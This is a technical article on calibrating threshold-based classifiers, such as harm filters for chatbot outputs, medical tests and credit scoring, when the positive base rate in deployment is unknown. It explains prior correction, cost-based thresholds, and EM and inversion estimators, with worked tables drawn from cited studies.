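# Calibrating threshold-based classifiers when the positive base rate is unknown

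## Scores, thresholds and base rates

A threshold-based classifier gives each case a score and labels the case positive if the score passes a cut-off, called the threshold, and negative otherwise. Spam filters, many medical tests and programs that screen a chatbot's output for harmful text work this way. The positive class is the one the classifier is meant to detect, such as spam, illness or harmful text. The base rate, π, is the share of cases in a population that truly belong to the positive class. Epidemiologists call it the prevalence, and Bayesian statisticians call it the prior.

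A classifier's developers normally know the base rate in their test data because they assembled the data, but often nobody knows the base rate in the population where the classifier will be used. Most of the usual accuracy measures depend on this population's base rate, as do the meaning of a score and the best threshold.

### The same classifier at 50% and at 1%

Suppose a classifier is meant to flag a chatbot's harmful outputs, which are the positive class. At its current threshold, it flags 90% of the harmful outputs. This is its true positive rate, or TPR (medical writers say sensitivity, and computer scientists often say recall). It also flags 5% of the harmless outputs, which is its false positive rate, or FPR. It passes the other 95% of harmless outputs, and that share, 1 − FPR, is its specificity.

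An engineer tests the classifier on 10,000 outputs, half of them harmful. A four-cell table, which statisticians call a confusion table, holds the result:

| Base rate 50% | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 (true positives) | 250 (false positives) | 4,750 |
| Not flagged | 500 (false negatives) | 4,750 (true negatives) | 5,250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

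Of the 4,750 flagged outputs, 4,500 are harmful. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, is 94.7%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is 9,250 out of 10,000, or 92.5%.

The classifier then goes to work on live traffic, where 1% of outputs are harmful:

| Base rate 1% | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
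| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision has dropped to 90 out of 585, or 15.4%, even though the classifier still catches 90% of harmful outputs and still flags 5% of harmless ones. It dropped because there are now 99 harmless outputs for every harmful one, compared with one in the test, so more of the flags are false alarms. The calculation is easiest in odds. A harmful output is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of harm before the flag by 18 gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99.

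Accuracy meanwhile rises from 92.5% to 94.95%. It is the average of the classifier's 90% success rate on harmful outputs and its 95% success rate on harmless ones, weighted by how common each kind is, and nearly all outputs in live traffic are harmless. A program that flagged nothing would score 99%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, reject accuracy as a measure of safety graders for this reason.

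The tables are also a warning to anyone who wants to know how much harm there is. The flagged rate, meaning the share of all cases that the classifier flags before any correction, is 5.85% in live traffic, nearly six times the true 1%. It comes from

flagged rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

and the second term does not fade as π shrinks. On traffic with no harmful outputs whatever, the classifier would still flag 5%. At a base rate of 50% the error runs mildly the other way, to 47.5%, because misses there outnumber false alarms. The two cancel at a base rate of one third. Anyone who knows the TPR and FPR can solve the equation for π, which is the starting point for estimating a base rate from unlabelled cases.

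Both base rates in the example are realistic, though the lower one is still high compared with some live traffic. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used a 50% base rate, testing guardrail classifiers (filters that sit between a language model and its users) on 100 harmful and 100 non-harmful records. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages in live traffic show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. These are initial estimates, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them a good deal. If the 0.05% figure is right, a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, run over a million messages, would find 450 of the 500 real cases and raise 49,975 false alarms. The base rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI's figure for psychosis or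 mania is 0.07% of users active in a given week, seven times its figure for messages.

When positives are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the FPR. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this for software that detects break-ins on computer networks, assuming a site that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to an attack. Even a detector that missed none of the 20 would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson's frequencies were guesses, but the social media company Pinterest faces the same problem in practice. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that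 where 0.1% of views go to violating content, an FPR of 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections false. They therefore prioritise avoiding false positives over catching every violation when they tune their labelling model.

A weaker classifier can have low precision even when the base rate is not very low. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, has a likelihood ratio of about 4.3 for violent offences. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives its precision as 47% in data with a base rate of 17.3%, and projects 18% at a base rate of 5% and 8% at 2%. Both projections assume that the likelihood ratio stays at 4.3 when the population changes.

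### Label shift

The second confusion table relies on the same assumption, since it reuses the test's TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.05 for live traffic. This is valid under label shift (called prior shift in older work), where the base rate changes but the distribution of cases within each class does not.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002), an early paper on correcting for a changed base rate, considers the case-control study. In such a study, researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, measure everyone, and train a classifier on the measurements. Because they choose participants by diagnosis alone, the sick and healthy groups each resemble the sick and healthy people in the wider population, but their proportions are artificial. A doctor who then uses the classifier on new patients may face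 any base rate, while the classifier's estimates still reflect a base rate of one half. Its probabilities are therefore wrong, and decisions based on them can be wrong too.

Base rates can also change without anyone intending it. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. For months it classifies about 0.1% of patients as positive, then the rate jumps to 5%. If an outbreak is the cause, pneumonia has become more common but probably looks the same on an X-ray as before, which is called label shift. The alternative assumption, covariate shift, is that the mix of symptoms changes while the chance of disease given a symptom stays the same. Lipton and colleagues show how this assumption can fail with a classifier that sees only whether a patient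 coughs. During an epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia, even though pneumonia patients cough no more than before.

Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class doesn't change, so the TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold don't change either. If the harmful outputs in live traffic were subtler than those in the test, the TPR would fall, and the second table would show too many true positives and too few false negatives.

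### Measures that ignore the base rate

Any measure that depends only on the TPR and FPR is equally stable. The simplest is Youden's J, which is TPR − FPR. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, and it is 0.85 for the example in both populations. Collot and colleagues use the equation for the flagged rate to show that any difference in the base rate appears in the flagged rate multiplied by J. If harm in live traffic doubled from 1% to 2%, the flagged rate would rise by only 0.85 percentage points, from 5.85% to 6.70%.

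Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it gives the same information as J on a more familiar scale. In the example it is 92.5% at any base rate. Plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy when the classes are the same size.

J and balanced accuracy describe a classifier at one threshold, whereas the AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. A moderator cannot determine from these measures how many of today's alarms are false. For example, the two confusion tables have the same J of 0.85, but their precisions differ by a factor of six.

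All of this assumes that everyone agrees on the label orientation, meaning which class counts as positive and which end of the score indicates it. Suppose a program outputs a safety score, high for harmless outputs, and a colleague reads it as a harm score with the same threshold. The TPR becomes 0.10, the FPR 0.95 and J −0.85. A negative J indicates a reversed reading. By contrast, making "harmless" the positive class and reading the score accordingly leaves J at 0.85 but changes precision and F1, a common measure that combines precision with TPR.

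### Three tasks called calibration

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, finds the terminology of that literature somewhat inconsistent. The word "calibration" is itself confusing because people use it for at least three tasks, which depend on the base rate in different ways.

The oldest meaning of calibration, making scores match frequencies, comes from weather forecasting. A calibrated score equals the true frequency of positives among the cases that receive it, so if ten outputs score 0.7, seven of them should be harmful. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If 1% of outputs in live traffic were harmful,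 a program that scored every output 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding harm.

Calibration in this sense depends on the base rate, because the share of positives among cases with a given score depends on how common positives are overall. Suppose that in the half-harmful test 400 of the 5,000 harmful outputs score 0.8, and 100 of the 5,000 harmless ones do. Four fifths of the outputs with that score are harmful, so the score is calibrated. In live traffic, the same proportions of each class yield 8 harmful outputs and 198 harmless ones, so less than 4% of the outputs that score 0.8 are harmful. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that calibration is normally relative to one distribution of cases. An engineer with a labelled random sample of live traffic can recalibrate without looking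 up π, but only because the sample already reflects it.

"Calibrating" can also mean choosing the threshold. Whether this requires the base rate depends on the aim. Suppose a higher threshold would lower the TPR to 0.70 and the FPR to 0.01. It would raise the number of errors from 750 to 1,550 in the half-harmful test but lower it from 505 to 129 in live traffic, so minimizing errors requires knowing the base rate. The relative harm of each kind of error also matters. In live traffic, the higher threshold misses 20 more harmful outputs and avoids 396 false alarms, which is worse overall if one miss does more damage than about 20 false alarms. With calibrated scores, the threshold depends only on the relative harm of the two errors. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a false positive is four times as harmful as a false negative, so the right threshold is 0.8. The base rate still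 matters in this case because calibrated scores take it into account. Other aims don't require the base rate. One can cap the FPR or, as Collot and colleagues advise, choose the threshold with the largest J. Maximizing J would keep the current threshold in both populations, which means 376 more errors in live traffic than with the higher threshold.

The third job is correcting a reported rate, which has become common now that developers use language models, prompted or fine-tuned, to grade the outputs of other models. The share of outputs that such a grader, called a judge, marks as harmful or correct is a flagged rate, with the same faults as any other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. On average, this judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below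 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. The correction starts with measuring the judge's TPR and FPR on a calibration set, a collection of cases with trusted labels, which here come from human graders. A calibration set can also be used to set a threshold.

Estimating the base rate does not require knowing it in advance. The calibration set also does not have to match the population's mix of classes, because the TPR depends only on its positive cases and the FPR only on its negative ones.

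Calibrating scores and estimating the base rate are separate tasks in practice, but a perfect solution to the first also provides a solution to the second. Moreo proves that the average of perfectly calibrated scores over a population equals its base rate, so anyone who had such scores for a new population could calculate how common positives are in it.

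## Correcting scores and thresholds for a base rate that is given

Sometimes an engineer knows the base rate in deployment or is willing to assume one. For example, a moderation team may have labelled a random sample of last week's messages, or a bank may have forecast how many borrowers will default. If label shift holds, that base rate is enough to correct every score without retraining or more labels.

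### The correction formula

Take a score s that is calibrated in a test population with base rate π₀, and a new population with base rate π. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with this score is positive are the prior odds, π₀/(1 − π₀), multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio, just as for a flag. Under label shift the likelihood ratio is the same in both populations, so only the prior odds change:

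new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

In probabilities, the corrected score is

s′ = (π/π₀)s ÷ [(π/π₀)s + ((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))(1 − s)].

The numerator is the probability of the positive class times the ratio of its new base rate to its old one. The denominator is the numerator plus the matching product for the negative class, so the two corrected probabilities sum to 1. Saerens and colleagues (2002) derive the formula for any number of classes and already call it well known. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, notes that a version for logistic regression dates from 1979 at the latest.

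The correction is simplest in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(s′) = logit(s) + logit(π) − logit(π₀).

The correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every score. For a classifier tested at a 50% base rate and deployed at 1%, that amount is −4.595, because logit(0.01) is −4.595 and logit(0.5) is 0. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.944, which become −1.651, a probability of about 0.16. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.039, which matches the earlier count of 8 harmful outputs among 206.

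The same arithmetic applies to the precision of a yes-or-no flag. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector had a precision of 1.00 in a pool where every case was positive and 0.91 in a pool where 82% were. Treating precision as a fixed property of the detector and averaging these values would give an estimate of 0.955 for a third pool, where the base rate was 10.5%. The measured precision there was 0.183. Bayes' rule predicted 0.177, though that calculation had the advantage of using the TPR from the third pool itself.

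The formula also requires the old base rate, π₀. For a trained classifier, this is normally the share of positives in the training data. A language model that classifies cases from a prompt alone has no training data for the task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, instead use an "implicit prior", the average probability the model gives each class over a set of unlabelled cases. They tested it on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over user-defined options, and used the EM procedure to estimate the new base rates from unlabelled cases. On a hate speech dataset with shifted class frequencies, the correction lowered Jev's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) only from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating on labelled cases before applying EM lowered it to 0.071.

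Using the true class shares as the old prior was worse than making no correction. Jev and two similar models gave hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, although it made up 31% of the cases, so their scores did not reflect its true share.

### Adding the cost of errors

A corrected score is a probability, and turning it into a decision requires a view on how bad each kind of error is. If a case has probability p of being positive, flagging it costs (1 − p) × cost(FP) on average, where FP is a false positive. Passing it costs p × cost(FN), where FN is a false negative, or miss. Flagging is cheaper when

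p > cost(FP) ÷ [cost(FP) + cost(FN)].

Silva Filho and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 follows from this rule when a false positive is four times as bad as a miss. The standard reference for the rule in machine learning is Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, although doctors had similar rules by the 1970s. The rule is right only if p is correct for the population being classified, so Elkan also proves a theorem for adjusting p to a new base rate, which is the same prior correction described earlier.

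An engineer can also leave the scores alone and convert the threshold to the old scale:

old-scale threshold, in odds = [cost(FP)/cost(FN)] × [π₀/(1 − π₀)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose positives make up 50% of the test set but 1% of cases in deployment. If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the threshold on the uncorrected scores rises from 0.5 to 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. Many classifiers give few or no scores that high, in which case the best policy is to flag almost nothing. If a miss is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, on the corrected scores. On the uncorrected scores, the odds are 99/20 = 4.95, so the threshold is about 0.83.

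Costs, and therefore the best threshold, can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction when the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 transaction when it is above 4%.

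### Why both routes give the same decisions

The correction multiplies the odds of every score by the same positive number, so it preserves their ranking. A corrected score is above 0.048 exactly when the original score is above 0.83, so applying the 0.048 threshold to corrected scores flags the same outputs as applying the 0.83 threshold to the original scores. An engineer who combined the two methods by mistake, applying the 0.83 threshold to corrected scores, would flag only outputs whose original score was above 0.998.

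The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change either. Both methods only choose a different point on the same ROC curve, so neither makes the classifier better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling the training data produced classifiers on the same curve as moving the threshold or adjusting the costs. If a learning method uses a threshold of 0.5 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, Elkan's formula for resampling keeps a twentieth of the negative training cases. But Elkan argues that changing the balance of positive and negative cases has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost rule to the resulting probabilities.

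Correcting the scores is more useful when people read them as probabilities or when costs differ between cases, as with the credit card payments. Moving the threshold is enough when only the decision matters.

Correcting scores for the base rate can change accuracy substantially because it moves some cases across the threshold. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on three medical datasets with equal numbers of patients from each class, then tested them on patients of whom 20% belonged to the rarer class. Correcting with the true base rate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. Assigning every patient to the more common class would have scored 80%, which is better than the corrected results for diabetes and liver disorders. If scores are calibrated and both kinds of error count equally,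 the corrected rule should do at least that well on average. Each network was trained on only 100 patients, and its scores were probably miscalibrated before the correction.

### A base rate that is wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose that 1% of outputs in live traffic are harmful but the engineer assumes 10% or 0.1%. The effect of this error depends on how the scores are distributed, so the table uses an idealized classifier. In the half-harmful test, the log-odds of its scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 4.5 for harmful outputs and −4.5 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 3 for both. The scores are therefore perfectly calibrated at a 50% base rate, and the AUROC is 0.98. A miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, and the last three columns are for 10,000 live outputs, of which 100 are harmful.

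| Assumed base rate | A score of 0.95 becomes | Threshold on the old scale | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correction) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 3,050 | 3,060 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.31 | 4 | 1,075 | 1,150 |
| 1% (true) | 0.16 | 0.83 | 17 | 208 | 540 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 42 | 25 | 870 |

(The totals use unrounded numbers of misses.)

Guessing a base rate ten times too high roughly doubles the cost, and guessing ten times too low raises it by about 60%. Either guess is much better than no correction, which has a higher cost than the 2,000 for flagging nothing. With other costs or a weaker classifier, the figures would differ, and guessing too high might be safer than guessing too low.

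A tenfold error in a small base rate shifts every log-odds score by about 2.3 or 2.4, which has the same effect on decisions as misjudging the costs of errors. If the true base rate is 1% and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an engineer who assumes a base rate of 10% makes the same decisions as one who knows the base rate but believes a miss is 220 times as bad. Assuming 0.1% is equivalent to believing a miss is only twice as bad. When the base rate is too uncertain for a single guess, an engineer can choose a threshold that performs acceptably over a range of base rates.

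### Why perfect calibration does not survive label shift

As the score of 0.8 illustrated, scores that are calibrated at one base rate are not calibrated at another. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that this is true even of the best possible classifier. They draw points on a plane from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for each class, and score each point with its exact probability of being positive when the classes are equally common. These scores are perfectly calibrated on that population, and no classifier could make fewer errors on it. They then raise the base rate to 80%, which quadruples each point's odds of being positive. Of the points scoring 0.4, 73% are now positive rather than 40%, and of those scoring 0.6, 86% are positive rather than 60%.

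The prior correction restores calibration completely when the scores and base rates are exact. In practice both contain errors, and Podkopaev and Ramdas prove an upper bound on the resulting calibration error. One part of the bound comes from errors in the assumed base rates. The other is the original calibration error multiplied by twice the ratio of the larger class weight to the smaller, where a class's weight is its new base rate divided by its old one. The multiplier is 8 when the positive base rate changes from 50% to 80%. A change from 50% to 1% raises it to 198, which is usually too large for the bound to be useful.

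This is a worst case, and the real effect depends on where the error lies. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that an error in a score's log-odds stays the same size after the correction, while the error in probability can grow or shrink. When the base rate again moves from 50% to 1%, a score of 0.50 that should have been 0.51 is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point after correction. A score of 0.98 that should have been 0.99 becomes 0.33 when it should be 0.50. So when positives are rare in deployment, calibration matters most at the top of the old scale, where a test set may have few negative cases to check it against.

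Some common recalibration methods can't correct for a new base rate. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by one fitted number, so a score of 0.5, whose log-odds are zero, always stays at 0.5. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 medical image tasks, with equal classes in development and imbalances of up to 10 to 1 in deployment. Temperature scaling left a calibration error that grew with the imbalance. The error stayed close to zero when they also added a constant to the log-odds and weighted each calibration case by the ratio of its class's new base rate to the old one. In the two-class tasks, decisions based on these scores had an error rate 25% lower on average than decisions based on the raw scores, and the benefit remained when the assumed base rates were slightly wrong. Thresholds tuned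 on the development data did not transfer to the deployment data. Godau and colleagues also found that only one of 53 papers that had used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, show that under label shift, recalibrating on plentiful old data and then adjusting for the base rate takes fewer labelled cases from the new population than recalibrating on new cases alone. By their bounds, making the squared error of the scores 100 times smaller takes about 100 times as many new labels with the two-step method, and about 1,000 times as many with new cases alone.

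### Other ways to match a known base rate

Banks have faced this problem for decades. A lender estimates each borrower's probability of default from past loans, then has to adjust the estimates to the default rate it expects in its current portfolio, which regulators may require it to set cautiously high. One common practice is scaling, which multiplies every probability by the same number so that the average matches the expected rate. Moving the base rate from 1% to 5% this way multiplies each probability by five, so a borrower with a 25% chance of default ends up at 125%. Capping the result at 100% removes the impossible value but treats some borrowers as certain to default. The prior correction, which is also popular with lenders, keeps every probability that starts below 100% below 100%. For the same change in base rate, it turns 25% into 63%.

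Tasche compares eight methods on an invented portfolio with 17 credit grades, and stresses that many different adjustments can produce the same average, so the expected default rate doesn't determine each borrower's probability. In the example, the default rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the mix of grades changes in a way that label shift could not produce. Five of the methods, which Tasche calls quasi moment matching, aim to match both the expected default rate and the old AUROC of 0.80. Another method assumes "factorizable joint shift", a looser condition than label shift. It moves all log-odds by a constant, as the prior correction does, but chooses the constant so that the average probability equals the expected default rate.

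| Method | Average probability of default (target 0.050) | Implied AUROC | Average square root of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped scaling | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Prior correction (label shift) | 0.060 | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 0.050 | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Quasi moment matching (five methods) | 0.049–0.050 | 0.799–0.803 | 0.179–0.192 |

The implied AUROC is the AUROC the grades would have in the new portfolio if the adjusted probabilities were right, so it can rise even though no method here changes the order of the borrowers. The last column is a proxy for the capital a bank must hold, which grows more slowly than the probability of default. A higher figure is more cautious. Capped scaling is the least cautious because it implies that the grades distinguish defaulters from other borrowers much better than before, which a lender has no particular reason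 to believe.

Only the prior correction missed the 5% target, so Tasche calls it unreliable in this example. It missed because the portfolio was built to violate label shift, so the miss is little evidence of how the formula performs when label shift holds. The example also doesn't show which method is most accurate, because Tasche specified no true probabilities for the new portfolio. A lender who sees such a miss can conclude that label shift is doubtful or that the expected default rate is wrong. Tasche derives a related check from the AUROC.

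## Estimating the base rate from unlabelled cases

When the base rate is unknown, an engineer can often estimate it from unlabelled deployment cases. One method, inversion, corrects the flagged rate for the classifier's known errors. The other, maximum likelihood, finds the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely. Both assume label shift and need labelled cases from an earlier population. Inversion uses these cases to measure the TPR and FPR, while maximum likelihood uses them to calibrate the scores.

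### Inverting the error rates

The equation for the flagged rate can be written as

flagged rate = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR).

In a population with no positives, the flagged rate equals the FPR. In a population of nothing but positives, it equals the TPR. Between these extremes it rises in a straight line, so the base rate is the fraction of the distance from FPR to TPR that the flagged rate has covered:

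π = (flagged rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

The formula's denominator is Youden's J. For the chatbot classifier in live traffic, the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 0.01, which matches the true base rate of 1%.

Several fields arrived at this formula separately. Rogan and Gladen (1978) derived it in epidemiology to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Forman, who worked on quantification, the task of estimating the share of documents in each category, named it the adjusted count. In machine learning it is best known as black box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018, although Saerens and colleagues had already called it the standard procedure in 2002. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) derives it again for the share of malicious files in a collection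 without trusted labels, where the error rates themselves have to come from a simulation.

With more than two classes, each predicted label gives one equation. The share of cases that the classifier labels "cat" is the sum, over all true classes, of that class's share times the probability that the classifier labels its members "cat". Ten classes give ten equations in ten unknown shares. Black box shift estimation solves them for the ratio of each class's new share to its old one, which is the quantity the prior correction uses. It also has a version based on average scores. For two classes, this version is

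π = (average live score − average score of negatives) ÷ (average score of positives − average score of negatives),

where the averages for positives and negatives come from the calibration set. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because label shift keeps their distribution within each class the same whether or not they are good probabilities.

When positives are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the FPR. If the engineer measures the chatbot classifier's FPR as 4% instead of the true 5%, the estimated base rate is 2.15%, more than twice the true rate. If the measurement is 6%, the estimate is −0.18%, an impossible value that is usually replaced with zero. By contrast, a one-point error in the TPR moves the estimate only to 0.99% or 1.01%. A calibration set for estimating the base rate therefore needs many negative cases, so that the engineer can measure the FPR precisely.

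### Correcting and averaging the scores

Maximum likelihood uses the scores directly. Saerens and colleagues find the best base rate with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general technique for problems in which part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the true labels. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Take the old base rate, π₀, as the first guess.
2. Apply the prior correction to every score, as if the guess were the true base rate.
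3. Average the corrected scores, take the average as the new guess, and return to step 2 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives calibrated scores to 100 new cases. It gives a score of 0.9 to 26 of them and 0.1 to the other 74.

| Current guess | A score of 0.9 becomes | A score of 0.1 becomes | Average (next guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
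| 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.308 |
| 0.308 | 0.800 | 0.047 | 0.243 |
| 0.243 | 0.743 | 0.034 | 0.219 |
| 0.219 | 0.716 | 0.030 | 0.208 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0.200 | 0.692 | 0.027 | 0.200 |

The guesses converge to 0.20. At that base rate, the corrected scores predict about 18 positives among the 26 high-scoring cases and 2 among the 74 low-scoring ones. That makes 20 positives in 100 cases, which matches the base rate.

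Inversion gives the same answer. For the scores to be calibrated at a base rate of 50%, half of the training population must have scored 0.9 and half 0.1. A threshold between the two scores then has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, so the estimated base rate is (0.26 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.20. The methods agree exactly because the classifier gives only two scores, which hold no more information than a flag. With a full range of scores, the two estimates usually differ somewhat.

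The likelihood of a base rate is the probability of drawing the observed cases if that base rate were true. Its logarithm, apart from a constant, is the sum over all cases of

ln[(π/π₀)s + ((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))(1 − s)],

where the expression in square brackets is the denominator of the prior correction. No round of EM can lower this sum. Saerens and colleagues warned that the algorithm might nevertheless stop at a local peak instead of the highest one. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, removed this worry by proving that the log-likelihood is concave, so any peak is the highest. Any standard optimizer can therefore replace EM.

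Using the whole score gives a more precise estimate than using only whether the score passes a threshold. For the idealized classifier from the table of wrong base rates, with 10,000 outputs from a population in which 1% are harmful, EM has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points if the scores and error rates are exactly right. Inversion at a threshold of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.30 points. Much of this gap comes from the choice of threshold. At 0.98, inversion has a standard error of 0.16 points, because so few harmless outputs pass. An engineer can use one threshold to estimate the base rate and another to make decisions.

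Saerens and colleagues also use the likelihood to test whether the base rate has changed. Their test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods at the estimated and old base rates. With two classes and a large sample, it exceeds 6.6 only about 1% of the time if the base rate hasn't changed. For the 100 cases above, it is 24.0.

### The experiments of 2002

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with inversion on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset whose two classes come from different normal distributions. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with base rates from 10% to 90%. They averaged the results over ten runs.

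| True base rate | EM estimate | Inversion estimate | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Both methods gave estimates too close to 50%, and inversion was further off at every base rate except 50%, where the two were almost equally accurate. The comparison was probably unfair to inversion because Saerens and colleagues measured the error rates on the network's training cases, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new ones. An FPR that is too low leaves some false positives in the estimate, which makes a small base rate look larger. Black box shift estimation avoids this by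 measuring error rates on labelled cases kept out of training.

The errors in the estimated base rate had little effect on decisions. At a true rate of 10%, EM recovered 3.5 of the 3.9 points of accuracy that the true base rate would have added, and inversion recovered 3.0. When there was no shift (a true rate of 50%), correcting lowered accuracy by 0.1 points with EM and 0.2 with inversion. Correcting only when the likelihood test was significant would have prevented this loss, since the test was significant in none of the ten runs at 50% and in every run at the other base rates.

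The three medical datasets, which had a true base rate of 20%, were harder. For diabetes, EM estimated the base rate at 24.8% and inversion at 31.3%. Correcting with the true rate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3%, compared with 76.3% using the EM estimate and 74.4% using the inversion estimate. For liver disorders, inversion's estimate of 21.5% was closer to the true rate than EM's 24.6%, but accuracy after correction was almost the same, at 75.5% with inversion and 75.7% with EM.

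Saerens and colleagues also deliberately worsened the scores by cutting the Ringnorm training set in stages from 1,000 cases to 100. The average gap between the network's scores and the ideal ones grew from about 0.11 to 0.20. Across all these conditions, EM overestimated a true base rate of 20% by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and inversion by 6.6. Shrinking the test set to 100 cases hardly changed the average estimate. But an average over ten runs shows bias without showing how much individual estimates vary, so the result doesn't mean that 100 unlabelled cases are enough for one reliable estimate.

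### Overconfident scores

EM's estimate depends on how well calibrated the scores are. Suppose a network sorts the 100 cases above in the same way but is overconfident, giving scores of 0.99 and 0.01 where 0.9 and 0.1 would be calibrated. EM then converges to 25.5% instead of 20%. In effect, it performs an inversion with the error rates that the scores imply, a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.01, so it treats nearly every high-scoring case as a true positive. If the network were underconfident and gave 0.8 and 0.2, EM would converge to 10%. Inversion gives 20% in both cases, because it uses measured error rates and the flags haven't changed.

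Modern neural networks are often badly calibrated, which is partly why researchers became interested in black box shift estimation and in RLLS, a 2019 refinement that penalizes large departures from the old class shares. Alexandari and colleagues pointed out that nobody had compared either method with EM. Both methods need labelled cases that the network has not trained on, and an engineer could use those cases to calibrate the scores before running EM.

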